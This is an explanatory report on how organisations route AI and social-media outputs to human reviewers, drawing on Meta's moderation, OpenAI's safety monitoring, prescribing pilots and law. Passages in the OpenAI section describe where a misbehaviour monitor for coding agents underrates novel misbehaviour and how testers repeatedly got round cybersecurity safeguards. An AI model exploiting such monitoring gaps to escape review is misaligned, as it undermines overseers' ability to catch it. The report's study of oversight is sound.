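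Using an AI as the second reader is cheaper, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that language models were poor at noticing omissions in clinical notes. Five types of remedy, including more votes per note and rewritten instructions, didn't make them reliable enough to use on single notes.

### Telling reviewers why an item was escalated

Reviewers may read an answer more carefully if they know it is in the queue because a mistake could injure a child. Kunar and colleagues found some evidence for this when they had untrained volunteers look for rare cancers in mammograms. The volunteers missed fewer cancers when the instructions stressed the medical importance of the task. Signing a pledge to do their best made no difference on the mammograms. Falsely telling volunteers that they were missing about 40 percent of cancers reduced misses but increased false alarms. An employer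 that misled its reviewers this way would also soon lose their trust.

When an item is sent to review because of a low score, the organisation has to decide whether to show the reviewer the AI's uncertain answer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs under UK law. One withholds the uncertain prediction, and a person decides without it. The other, called selective friction, shows the prediction with a yellow flag. The paper's examples are a lender assessing loan applicants and a judge considering the risk of reoffending.

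They prefer flagging low-confidence predictions to withholding them, on legal grounds. Models tend to be less confident about small groups, so withholding predictions would send more of those people into a slower and less consistent process. Under the Equality Act 2010, this could be indirect discrimination unless the organisation could show it was a proportionate way to reduce errors. Flagging keeps everyone in the same process and discards no information.

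Sargeant and colleagues ran no experiment, and they acknowledge that whether the flag leads to better decisions is an open question. A lender might ignore the flag, or might treat it as permission to refuse someone the model would have accepted. They cite research finding that most human overrides of algorithms were no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage. Flags also become less effective if they appear too often. Sargeant and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their reasons whether they agree or disagree with the model. They think this is probably the best protection against rubber-stamping.

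A reviewer could also decide first and then see the flagged prediction. The reviewer would still have the prediction's information but would be less influenced by the AI's answer, although the review would take more time.

Showing a confidence figure for every answer is riskier. Dratsch suggested in an RSNA press release that displaying the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. That can only work if the figure is informative. In a category where the AI gives wrong answers high confidence figures, seeing "97 percent confident" would encourage the reviewer to approve the mistake. Showing the category's measured error rate would be better.

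### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) makes a more fundamental criticism, arguing that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argues that the policies make matters worse, because having a reviewer reassures the public and lets agencies adopt flawed systems. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the reviewer instead of on those who chose the system. Sargeant and colleagues see a similar incentive in current UK data protection law, under which a firm may avoid certain safeguards by adding a person to the process, even if that person approves nearly everything.

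Measuring catch rates addresses the first part of this criticism because it shows whether reviewers can do the job. Green proposes requiring agencies to produce such evidence before they rely on human oversight. A result like the 13.6 percent for coding agents would show that human review was a safeguard mostly in name.

If every reviewer's catch rate is low, the problem may lie outside the individual reviewers, and retraining them one by one is unlikely to solve it. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) reviews research on content moderation and identifies 14 factors that influence whether human involvement is meaningful. It treats people's part in designing and training an automated system as important, as well as their decisions on individual posts.

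Measuring how many errors reviewers catch can force a decision. Suppose the organisation in the three-category example will tolerate at most 10 wrong medication answers a day reaching customers. With 40 errors a day in the queue, reviewers have to catch at least 75 percent. If the organisation commits to that figure before launch and reviewers catch only 50 percent, it has to improve the reviews or the assistant, or stop the assistant from answering questions about medication. Measurement doesn't settle whether an organisation should use the system at all, or who is responsible for the errors that remain.

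## What social media moderation shows about triage

Social media companies were choosing which posts their reviewers should see long before most organisations had an AI assistant. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best documented case. Lykouris and Weng cite figures of about 15,000 reviewers and 60 billion new posts a month for Facebook in mid-2023, which works out to about 4 million posts a month per reviewer.

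Meta's review queues combine category and score. The company has also run two policies that depend mainly on category. One is based on who wrote the post, and the other on how serious the suspected violation is. The results of both are partly public.

### How a post reaches a reviewer

In *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues draw on their work at Facebook to describe how platforms usually moderated posts at the time. Classifiers check each post as it goes up. The platform may immediately remove a post that a classifier scores as very likely to break the rules. Paid reviewers check possible violations and posts that users report. While a flagged post awaits review, the platform may show it to fewer people, which limits the harm without removing a post that may not break the rules. Outside fact-checkers assess factual claims, and the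 platform automatically applies their verdicts to identical copies.

Posts with low scores that nobody reports normally get no review. But the platform can look again if a post becomes popular, since there is more evidence about it by then. For example, Halevy and colleagues say a post that has drawn 15 disbelieving comments in 1,000 views is more likely to be a hoax.

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook assigned reported and flagged posts to human reviewers. Every report or flag created a job labelled with the suspected violation, language, region and format, such as text or video. Jobs with similar attributes shared a queue, for example one for suspected hate speech from a particular market. The software gave reviewers only jobs that matched their recorded skills, and if nobody with the right language was available, it moved the job to another queue. A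 reviewer could clear the post, act against it or pass it on.

These queues are categories in this report's sense, but a post's category is only suspected. A user may report a post for nudity when they meant harassment, and the post may then go to a reviewer looking for the wrong thing.

Facebook built the QUEST simulator to test staffing changes before making them. In one example, reviewers in Texas handle queue A, while reviewers in India and the Philippines handle queues B and C. Moving queue B to Texas raises the share of time reviewers are busy from 96.4 to 99.6 percent and the average time to a decision from 189 to 1,343 seconds. A manager would expect this seven-fold increase so close to full capacity, given the waiting-time formula in the earlier section.

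This account is now partly out of date. By May 2025, Meta was also using language models to take posts out of review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rules, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The company said this gave reviewers more time for posts that were more likely to break the rules.

### Ranking posts by the value of a review

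Makhijani and colleagues measure the importance of a review job by its "review value", the bad experiences that the review prevents relative to its cost. A simple version depends on how many people will see the post, how severe the violation is and how long the review takes. The table uses invented figures, adds the probability of a violation and assumes that each post stays up until someone reviews it.

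| Post | Chance of a violation | Harm per 1,000 views if it is one | Views still to come | Review time | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video that may contain a threat | 20 percent | 50 | 5,000 | 5 minutes | 10 |
| Photo that may show nudity | 90 percent | 1 | 2,000 | 30 seconds | 3.6 |
| Last week's post, probably hate speech | 95 percent | 10 | 100 | 1 minute | 0.95 |
| Comment that may be bullying | 60 percent | 5 | 200 | 1 minute | 0.6 |

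The video should come first, although it is the least likely to be a violation. Ranking posts by the classifier's score would put it last and start with last week's post, which hardly anyone will see again. The formula is the same as the earlier section's formula for the value of a review, except that it splits harm into severity and views. The ranking needs both the category and the score, because severity depends mostly on the category and the chance of a violation depends mostly on the score.

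Facebook could not directly calculate the best order for reviewing posts. It had more jobs than its reviewers could finish, the number of jobs changed constantly, and it learned how severe a post was only when someone reviewed it. The number of views a post would get was also hard to predict. Makhijani and colleagues therefore compared ordering policies by replaying past jobs in a simulator.

Several classifiers may also flag the same post, and a score of 80 percent from one may mean something different from 80 percent from another. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's solution, a system that combined the classifiers' scores into one ranking and kept adjusting each classifier's weight as reviewers' decisions showed which were reliable. This raised Meta's main measure of moderation effectiveness by 13 percent. According to Lykouris and Weng, the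 method still relied on a post's average expected harm, so it could overlook types of post that are usually harmless but occasionally very harmful.

Platforms that rank comments by score also have to decide which scores to send for review. Many send reviewers the comments that a classifier scores as most toxic. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues compared this with sending the comments the model was most uncertain about. For the same amount of review, choosing by uncertainty consistently gave better combined results for the model and moderators.

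Reviewers can correct more mistakes by checking the comments a model is least certain about than by checking those it scores as most toxic. Suppose a platform automatically removes comments that are more likely than not to be toxic, and its scores are well calibrated. Reviewers would overturn about 5 of 100 removals with a toxicity score of 95 percent, but about 50 of 100 decisions with a score near 50 percent. Checking the most toxic comments makes more sense if the platform waits for human review before removing anything, because every toxic comment does harm while it waits. Uncertainty also doesn't measure severity, so a platform that ranked by uncertainty alone could spend its reviewers' time on borderline insults.

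### Extra review for selected accounts

Meta's cross-check programme chose posts for extra review based on who wrote them. Its lists included business partners and government leaders. If the normal process found that a listed account's post broke the rules, the post stayed up until further reviewers confirmed the decision. A reasonable argument for this policy is that wrongly removing a president's statement or a journalist's report does more damage than wrongly removing a holiday photo.

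The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions independently, examined the programme in 2022. It found that decisions on posts from listed accounts took more than five days on average, and that the posts stayed fully accessible in the meantime. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* reports that Meta's target was between 12 hours and five days, but that decisions in the United States took about 12 days on average, and one took 222 days.

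Such delays defeat most of the purpose of a review. A post that gets half of its remaining views each day will have had 97 percent of its views after five days. Delays do more harm when an account has many followers, because its violations reach more people. Meta's policy considered the greater harm of wrongly removing these accounts' posts, but not the greater harm of leaving their violations up. Meta could have limited the posts' reach while they awaited review, or set a deadline after which the first decision took effect.

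The Board also objected that ordinary users' posts were much less likely to reach reviewers who could apply the full range of Meta's rules. Access was uneven even among people whose posts mattered to the public, because Meta had clear criteria for business partners and government leaders but not for journalists and civil society groups. The category that determined who got careful review was therefore a poor match for the harm it was supposed to prevent.

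It is also unclear whether the extra reviews that caused these delays made decisions more accurate. According to Platformer, Meta gave the Board no information showing that it had compared the accuracy of cross-check decisions with that of its normal quality control.

Meta had already begun to rely less on lists. In 2021, it added a second system that uses an algorithm to select posts from any user for extra review, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*. This is closer to a combined rule, since an important post can qualify even if its author is unknown. However, both systems had a constant backlog, so better selection did not make up for the shortage of reviewers.

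The programme still exists in a different form. In April 2024, Meta renamed the programme's list-based part Secondary Sensitive Entity Review. Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2025) describes talks with the Board in March 2025 about covering more users. The talks led Meta to invest more in Dynamic Multi Review, a system that gets more than one review for some posts. The report gives no new figures for delay or accuracy.

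### Proactive checks only for severe violations

In January 2025, Meta began to rely more on users to report less severe violations before it acted on them. Its software continued to search for illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Whether a post needed a complaint to get attention thus depended on how serious its category was.

Meta also changed how it used scores. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the confidence others needed to remove a post, and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. A higher threshold implies a judgement about harm. For example, removing posts only above 90 percent confidence makes sense if wrongly removing a harmless post is nine times as bad as leaving up a violating one. Because Meta made these changes together, its results can't show how much of the effect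 came from the category rule.

Meta estimated that in December 2024, when it was removing millions of items a day, one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 percent.

Those percentages refer to the number of mistakes, which also falls when a company removes less. Suppose a platform cuts its removals from 100 to 50 and the share that are wrong from 15 to 9 percent. Mistakes fall by 70 percent, from 15 to 4.5, but correct removals also fall, from 85 to 45.5. Meta's own reports show that it did remove less, halving the amount of harmful content it removed automatically, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

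Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better measure of accuracy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91 and 92 percent for the end of June 2026. The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80 to 90 percent, so removals have probably become more accurate, though by much less than the 75 percent figure suggests.

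Meta measures what it misses by having people label a sample to estimate prevalence, the share of all content views that go to violating content. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook changed more.

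| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07 percent | |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09 percent | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | Higher, with no figure in the summary | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20 percent | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which affected labelling |
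| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16 percent | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21 percent | Real-world events |

The latest figure is about three times the first, but the two are not comparable because the labelling changed. The figures for early 2025 are more informative, because Meta attributes part of that rise to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) explains that prevalence fell after the company adjusted its proactive detection late in 2025. The rise and the later fall both suggest that less proactive checking let more violent content through. Bullying on Facebook rose again in the third quarter of 2025, but Meta attributed this largely to the same labelling changes.

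The increases look small as a share of all views, but they may not be small for the people targeted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers before and after the change. Ynetnews reports that expressions of hate rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

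Both could be right, because the increase amounts to about 47,000 comments, which would hardly register on a platform with tens of billions of posts a month. An average over the whole platform therefore cannot show whether a policy has failed a small group. The counts also have a weakness, since lawmakers may simply have received more comments of every kind. Measuring the share of comments that were abusive would settle that.

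### Handing reviews to AI

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would move much of its enforcement to more advanced AI and rely less on the outside companies that employ many of its reviewers. It said people would still make the highest-risk decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, a rule that assigns these decisions to people by category alone.

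According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only if it consistently does better than existing methods. Early results were good in some categories. One system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any team had caught.

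The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising Financial Times reporting, says that language models had already taken over about half of Meta's human review requests. Meta planned to raise the share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. It also told staff to replace Google's Gemini with its own model, Muse Spark. Meta would then need to retest any thresholds set for Gemini.

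By November, Meta was saying that its AI systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises the very different account that Meta employees gave the Guardian. They said the AI often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had shrunk to half or two thirds of their former size, and users found it harder to get a wrong decision corrected.

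These accounts are compatible, because an average can improve while some categories get worse. Suppose 90 percent of reviewers' mistakes were in widely used languages and 10 percent were in other languages. If AI cut mistakes by 20 percent in the first group and increased them by 50 percent in the second, the total would still fall by 13 percent. The early results also suggest large differences between categories. If the AI finds twice as many violations in one category but only 10 percent more on average, the gains in other categories must be much smaller, and some may be losses.

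Neither side has published the figures needed to compare the AI systems with human reviewers. Meta has not released error rates for people and AI by violation type and language, nor has it said how many cases it tested or how severe the mistakes were. It says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but this is a measure of coverage, not accuracy. The employees describe real failures, but their accounts don't show how common these are or whether human reviewers made fewer. A fair test would give the same random sample of posts to human reviewers and the AI systems, and report results separately for each category and language.

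Such a test may become harder to run. The Decoder reports that Meta's models learn from human reviewers' past decisions, and there will be fewer new decisions as human review shrinks. Meta is also starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. If the measuring model misses the same violations as the enforcing model, those violations will appear in neither the removals nor the prevalence figures. Having people label a random sample without AI would guard against this.

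Meta reported that the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 percent at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The company credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement, and it may well be right. But Meta had said that its reports after March would also reflect the use of AI in measurement, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from the new way of measuring.

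The Oversight Board, which has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, may be able to say more. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the March plan's potential benefits, including fewer wrongful removals. The Board had previously called for independent oversight of the transition and for data that would let outsiders judge the system's performance. In October 2026, it opened an inquiry into the use of language models in moderation across the industry, described in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It has asked for public comments on how platforms should route content, escalate it to people and audit the results.

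### How Reddit moderators order their queue

Reddit leaves most triage choices to volunteer moderators. Each community's moderators review posts and comments in a shared queue. An item enters the queue when a user reports it, when it matches one of the community's AutoModerator rules, or when Reddit's spam detection catches it. AutoModerator works much like category routing, since moderators can set it to hold every comment that contains certain words.

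Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators who together moderated more than 400 communities. The moderators had no standard way of working through the queue. Some started at one end and cleared it like a daily checklist. Others looked first for the most urgent or severe items, or dealt with reports from people before automated flags. Some used the queue mainly to spot wider patterns, such as a thread that was getting out of hand.

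Most moderators regularly left the queue to look up the surrounding conversation, the user's history or earlier decisions about the same item, even though Reddit had added some of this information to the queue. They also had trouble coordinating, although the newer version of the queue showed when another moderator was active in it.

The survey relied on moderators' own descriptions and did not measure which order caught the most harm. But it shows that a carefully ranked queue may have little effect if reviewers can pick items in any order. A company that ranks AI outputs for review should check the order in which staff open them. If reviewers keep skipping the top items, they may be avoiding difficult work, or they may know something the ranking leaves out.

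Reviewers of AI outputs also need context. An answer about a dose may look correct until the pharmacist sees that the customer mentioned a kidney problem three messages earlier. The review screen should show the whole conversation, and the time allotted for each review should be long enough to read it.

### What carries over to AI outputs

Meta's basic arrangement suits many organisations that review AI outputs. They can use an item's category to choose a reviewer with the right skills, and the expected value of reviewing it to decide its place in the queue. They can also copy the practice of measuring wrongful removals and missed violations separately. The pharmacy would keep separate figures, in each category, for correct answers that reviewers blocked and wrong answers that reached customers.

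User reports work less well for AI outputs than for social media posts. Most people can recognise a threat or an insult, but a parent who is told the wrong dose usually has no way to know. An AI answer also tends to have fewer readers who could report it. If each person who sees harmful content has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it, a post with 10,000 views is almost certain to be reported, while an AI answer with one reader has only a 1 in 1,000 chance. A policy like Meta's, which waits for complaints about less severe problems, could work for wrong delivery dates, because customers notice when a parcel doesn't arrive, but it would be dangerous for medical or legal answers.

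Most AI answers have a single reader, so they have no direct equivalent of a post's view count. How often the assistant will repeat a mistake matters instead. If it gives the same wrong dose to 200 parents a week, correcting the leaflet it copies from helps all of them, not just the one family whose answer was corrected. Repeated errors should therefore go higher in the queue, provided someone passes the correction to the people who maintain the system.

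Perhaps the biggest difference between moderating posts and reviewing AI outputs is that platforms can remove a post later. A post does harm each time someone sees it, so removing it after a day still prevents further harm. An AI answer may do all its harm the first time someone acts on it, and an AI agent that deletes a customer's records has done the damage before any reviewer looks. Platforms can also show a doubtful post to fewer people while it waits for review, but an assistant must either send a customer the answer or hold it back. Organisations that use AI therefore need to review more of their high-harm outputs before release, and they need enough staff to do so without long delays.

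A social media moderator usually decides whether to keep or remove a post under written rules, which can take a few seconds. A reviewer who finds a mistake in an AI answer often has to work out the right answer and write it. Meta's review times are therefore a poor guide for planning an AI review team. An organisation should time its own reviewers on each category before deciding how much to escalate.

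## Category-based review at AI companies, in medicine and in law

AI developers also have far more conversations than their staff can read. OpenAI sorts conversations by topic before it judges whether they are dangerous. Utah's prescribing pilots and several laws involve a person in a whole class of decisions, however confident the system is.

### Topic first at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitoring system for two subjects, cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. A fast classifier checks only whether each conversation concerns either subject. If it does, a slower model called a safety reasoner classifies the content using a detailed list of threats and blocks high-risk responses. Accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a manual one.

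The first step routes text by category, so a student's question about how viruses copy themselves and a request for help with a weapon both go to the safety reasoner. The classifier's score measures how likely the text is to be about biology, not how dangerous it is. The safety reasoner then judges the individual item, as a per-item score would. The account thresholds also work like a score, but they can combine signs from many conversations, which helps against someone who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking questions. People review items only at the end, so the system can block a response without anyone reading it.

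The safety reasoner checks only the conversations that the classifier flags, so OpenAI prefers a classifier that flags too much. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers an earlier product with the same two steps, says the company chose a threshold that would catch at least 95 percent of biology-related content. OpenAI later published results for the whole system with its GPT-5.6 models. In the table, recall is the share of relevant content that a check flags, and precision is the share of flagged content that is relevant.

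| Check | Recall | Precision | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier for biology, 2025 | 96.0 percent | 73.7 percent | Content resembling ordinary traffic |
| Reasoning model for biology, 2025 | 83.8 percent | 64.7 percent | Deliberately hard cases |
| Whole system, biology, 2026 | 94.8 percent | Not given | Deliberately hard cases |
| Whole system, cybersecurity, 2026 | 80.6 percent | Not given | Deliberately hard cases |

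The two recall figures from 2025 come from tests on different material, so multiplying them to get about 80 percent for that system would be misleading.

OpenAI checks both the user's prompt and the model's response, and the 2026 results also show how much the second check adds. In biology, the prompt check caught 87.7 percent of the test cases, the response check caught 89.7 percent, and the reported total for both is 94.8 percent. If the two checks missed cases independently, the total would be 98.7 percent. In cybersecurity, the prompt check caught 74.9 percent and the response check caught 79.8 percent. The reported total is 80.6 percent, less than one point better than the response check alone, whereas independent checks would together catch 94.9 percent. Assuming that the total counts a case as caught when either check flags it, the two cybersecurity checks miss nearly the same cases.

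Precision on a test full of dangerous cases is also a poor guide to precision on real traffic. Suppose 1 in 10,000 biology conversations is dangerous, and the safety reasoner flags 84 percent of those and 1 percent of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would flag 84 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would be dangerous. This is a good reason to let software block individual responses and to have people review only accounts with stronger signs of misuse.

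Fixed test sets also leave out new attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found ways around GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers could see internal details that real attackers can't. OpenAI worked to fix the weaknesses they reported, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

A category can depend on the user as well as the topic. Security researchers write trial attacks to find out whether a flaw is real, but OpenAI's standard safeguards stop nearly all requests to write them. Vetted users can apply for an access programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4 percent of these tasks under the standard safeguards and 92 percent under the programme. Some limits remain under Daybreak Blue, where Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a separate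 set of arbitrary cybersecurity requests.

OpenAI has used a score to select records of its own coding agents for human review. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a monitor rates the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review records rated 3 or 4. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real records that staff had rated 3, and the monitor rated them 3 or higher in 97.6 percent of runs. It rated 63 borderline records 3 or higher 69 percent of the time.

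The monitor's instructions describe known kinds of misbehaviour. To test it on unknown kinds, OpenAI removed the description of each kind in turn and ran the monitor again. It still gave 95 percent of the severity 3 records at least a 2, but gave fewer than half of them a 3. Serious misbehaviour of a new kind could therefore often be rated just below the level that people usually read. OpenAI says it is developing extra stages that would flag unusual records with lower ratings for reviewers. Topic routing has a similar weakness, because the safety reasoner won't receive a new kind of threat that falls outside the chosen subjects.

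### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

People get involved much earlier when a user may be planning violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag a conversation or account and trained reviewers then read it in context. Reviewers can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

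In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described gun violence to ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees discussed the case and that some wanted to alert the Canadian police. The company decided the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent threat. It banned the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people, most of them at a local school.

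Victims' families have sued OpenAI, alleging that it knew enough to warn the police but failed to. OpenAI denies the claims. In April 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

Escalation worked in this case. Software found the account, people read the conversations, and OpenAI banned the user. A lower score threshold or a broader category would have made no difference, because the case had already reached people who could act. A company that measured only how many dangerous accounts reached its reviewers would count this one as a success.

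The dispute is about the later threshold for telling the police. Comparing expected losses, as Chow's rule does, can justify a very low threshold. Suppose that an attack does as much harm as 100,000 unnecessary police visits, and that a warning would prevent half of all attacks. OpenAI should then report anyone with more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of carrying out an attack. Almost no one it reported near that threshold would carry one out.

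Requiring an imminent and credible threat is a much stricter standard. One argument for it is that a police visit can do serious harm, especially to someone in a mental health crisis. People who fear being reported may also stop talking about violent thoughts, and the police can follow up only a limited number of warnings. The main argument against it is that someone can be dangerous without having named a date or a victim. OpenAI's April policy partly reflects this concern, since it allows a referral even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack.

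Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI said these referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. But the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests, so the total can't show whether OpenAI refers more cases than it did before the shooting, or whether it now refers too many or too few. Even complete records would be hard to interpret, because if a referred user never attacks anyone, the referral may have prevented an attack, or there may never have been any danger.

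In one referral that OpenAI cited, the company gave the FBI information about a Brazilian farmer, and the FBI passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities accused the man of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

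OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but according to Rijo it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country. It also announced that users it believes are under 18 will get less practical information about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Because this rule is based on category alone, OpenAI does not have to judge each teenager's intentions, but it still relies on software to predict users' ages.

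Companies have less discretion over child sexual abuse material. US law requires online services to report apparent cases to a national clearinghouse once they know about them, whether or not they think anyone is in imminent danger. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. A rule like this prevents a repeat of the debate over Tumbler Ridge, but it leaves much of the sorting to the organisation that receives the reports.

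Little is public about OpenAI's capacity to review conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that "cannot keep up" with the disturbing content. OpenAI's account of the process doesn't give the number of reviewers or the length of their queue. A correct decision about a threat may be useless if it comes a week late, so outsiders would learn more about the system if OpenAI published the typical time from flag to decision than they do from a count of referrals.

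### The privacy cost of human review

Every escalation lets a stranger read something that the user may not have told anyone else. OpenAI says that its safety reviewers have limited access to user information, use secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. But to judge whether someone is dangerous, they also read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time, which can make the review more intrusive as well as more accurate.

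*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors for a separate programme, in which they read real prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate ChatGPT's replies. Their job is to improve the model, not to investigate threats. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably had no idea contractors were reading their prompts.

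The loss of privacy from searching for dangerous users depends on how many harmless conversations people read. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so 200 referrals in a quarter amount to about one for every 4.5 million users. Staff would have read about 2,000 cases if one in ten led to a referral, and about 200,000 if one in a thousand did. OpenAI's figures don't show which estimate is closer.

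An organisation can add this harm to the reviewer's time when deciding whether a review is worthwhile. If the time counts as 1 unit and the loss of privacy as 4, an output needs five times the chance of error to justify a review as it would if only time counted. The pharmacy's customers would hardly mind someone reading a question about opening hours, but many would mind if it were about HIV medicines or contraception. Category routing tends to select these sensitive conversations because errors about health or violence do the most harm. A policy based only on scores would probably spread the intrusion over more subjects.

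The pharmacy can reduce this loss of privacy by hiding details that the reviewer doesn't need. A pharmacist checking a child's dose needs the child's age, weight and other medicines, but not the name or address. Limiting what reviewers see is harder when they assess a threat, because almost any detail could matter.

Deleting reviewed conversations promptly would also help, because stored conversations can reach people outside the company. OpenAI reports receiving 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. But deleting conversations too soon could prevent users from appealing bans or auditors from checking reviewers' decisions.

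### Review that loosens with evidence in Utah

In Nolla Health's acne pilot in Utah, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then checks prescriptions afterward, and moves to weekly samples after 500 patients, Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026. This is category review because each prescription gets the same check whatever the AI's confidence in it. The category is also narrow, since the AI can choose only from a short list of topical acne treatments, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

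The first 100 cases provide little evidence, because even if the physician finds no errors in them, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 percent. The table shows how the evidence grows with more cases, assuming the physician notices every error.

| Prescriptions reviewed with no errors | Highest plausible error rate | Chance that a problem affecting 1 in 1,000 patients would have appeared |
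|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 percent | 10 percent |
| 500 | 0.6 percent | 39 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 95 percent |

The last column matters because some patients need unusual care. A treatment may be fine for most people but unsuitable for someone who is pregnant or has a rare skin condition, and the first 100 patients may include no one like that. The company could test the AI separately on invented patients of this kind before any real ones are at risk.

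Whether an error rate of 3 percent is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors cause. A poorly chosen acne cream will usually irritate the skin or do nothing. If errors with another medicine were ten times as harmful, the state would need ten times as many error-free cases to show that the expected harm was equally low. A fixed review period of 100 patients would therefore be too short for many other drugs.

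Legion Health's psychiatric pilot requires more evidence before it loosens review. Its first agreement threshold allows at most four disagreements in 250 prescription decisions, so a system that only just passed could plausibly have a true disagreement rate as high as about 3.6 percent. Ten disagreements in the next 1,000 decisions would be a better basis for loosening review, but the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1.7 percent.

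Replacing prior approval with later review reduces safety only slightly for a cream that patients use for weeks, because a check the next day still prevents most of the harm. The same change would remove most of the protection when a medicine can do serious harm with the first dose.

A schedule like this also needs a way to increase review again. It would make sense to return to full review and restart the count if Nolla replaced the AI model, added a medicine to the list or began treating a different group of patients.

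### Legal duties of human review

Laws on automated decisions also set human involvement by type of decision. The three best-known rules ask for quite different things.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Those made or supported by "high-risk" AI systems | Oversee the system, with the ability to override or stop it |
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Make or properly review the decision, unless an exception applies |
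| Canada's directive, levels I and II | Federal decisions with little or moderate impact | Nothing before the decision |
| Canada's directive, levels III and IV | Federal decisions with high or very high impact | Make the final decision |

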